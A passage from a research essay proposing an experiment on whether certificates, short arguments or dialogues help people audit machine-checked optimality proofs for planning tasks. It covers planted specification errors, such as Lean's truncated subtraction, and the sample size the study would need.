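Later work has moved away from human readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, so that making solutions clearer doesn't make them less accurate. It leaves tests with people to future work. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a second language model does the checking. On 513 very hard exam questions, the answers that the method marked as high-confidence were right 59% of the time, and the others 31%. In engineering, however, the high-confidence answers were right only 31% of the time, and the others 56%.

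### An experiment on optimality proofs

An experiment could use small planning tasks with matching structures but different settings, such as lifts, warehouses and water tanks. Every reader would get a plain description of the real situation, the task file, the plan, the formal statement and the news that a checker had accepted the proof. A control group would get nothing more. Three other groups would each get one addition:

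- the raw certificate, such as the table of states from a blind search
- a short argument for the bound, like the five-line invariant
- a dialogue in which they can ask why the plan doesn't do something else

Half the tasks would be sound, and each of the others would contain one planted error that the checker can't catch:

| Place of the error | Example | Why the checker accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|
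| Model | The file omits a move that the real lift can make | The bound is true for the file |
| Statement | "Cost − 4 ≥ 0", in natural numbers | Lean's subtraction stops at 0, so this is true for any cost |
| Explanation | "The lift has to return to floor 1" | The checker never receives the explanation |

The subtraction error is realistic. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications by AI agents, lists it among the Lean-specific hazards that affected 48 of 80 problems. Only the two groups that receive an explanation would be exposed to errors in it.

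Readers would first decide whether to rely on the plan and, if not, point to the fault, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. They would then predict the minimum cost after several changes that the researchers describe in ordinary words. Finally, they would rate clarity and trust. The researchers should report acceptance rates for sound and faulty tasks separately, because a reader who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every sound task.

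If readers given the certificate, the argument or the dialogue do no better than the control group, then those who would leave proofs to a small checker are right that people gain nothing from reading them. The case for auditing also depends on the control group finding most of the errors in the model and the statement. If it misses most of them, as the results of Siu and colleagues suggest it might, an audit by an ordinary reader is of little use, and automatic tests or specialists would have to find the errors.

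Those who want people to understand proofs would expect the short argument to improve readers' predictions and help them find errors in the model by showing which moves matter. Better predictions alone would support only part of their case, since a planner can usually solve the changed task. If the raw certificate helped just as much, there would be little reason to shorten proofs. The dialogue might well get the best ratings without helping readers find more errors, in which case measuring only satisfaction would lead to choosing the wrong tool.

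The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. If the short argument raised the share of readers who find an error from 50% to 70%, and each reader judged one faulty task, the experiment would need about 93 readers per group, or about 370 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each judged several tasks. Some of the readers should be people who approve timetables for a living, because most of the existing studies tested students, programmers and online volunteers.
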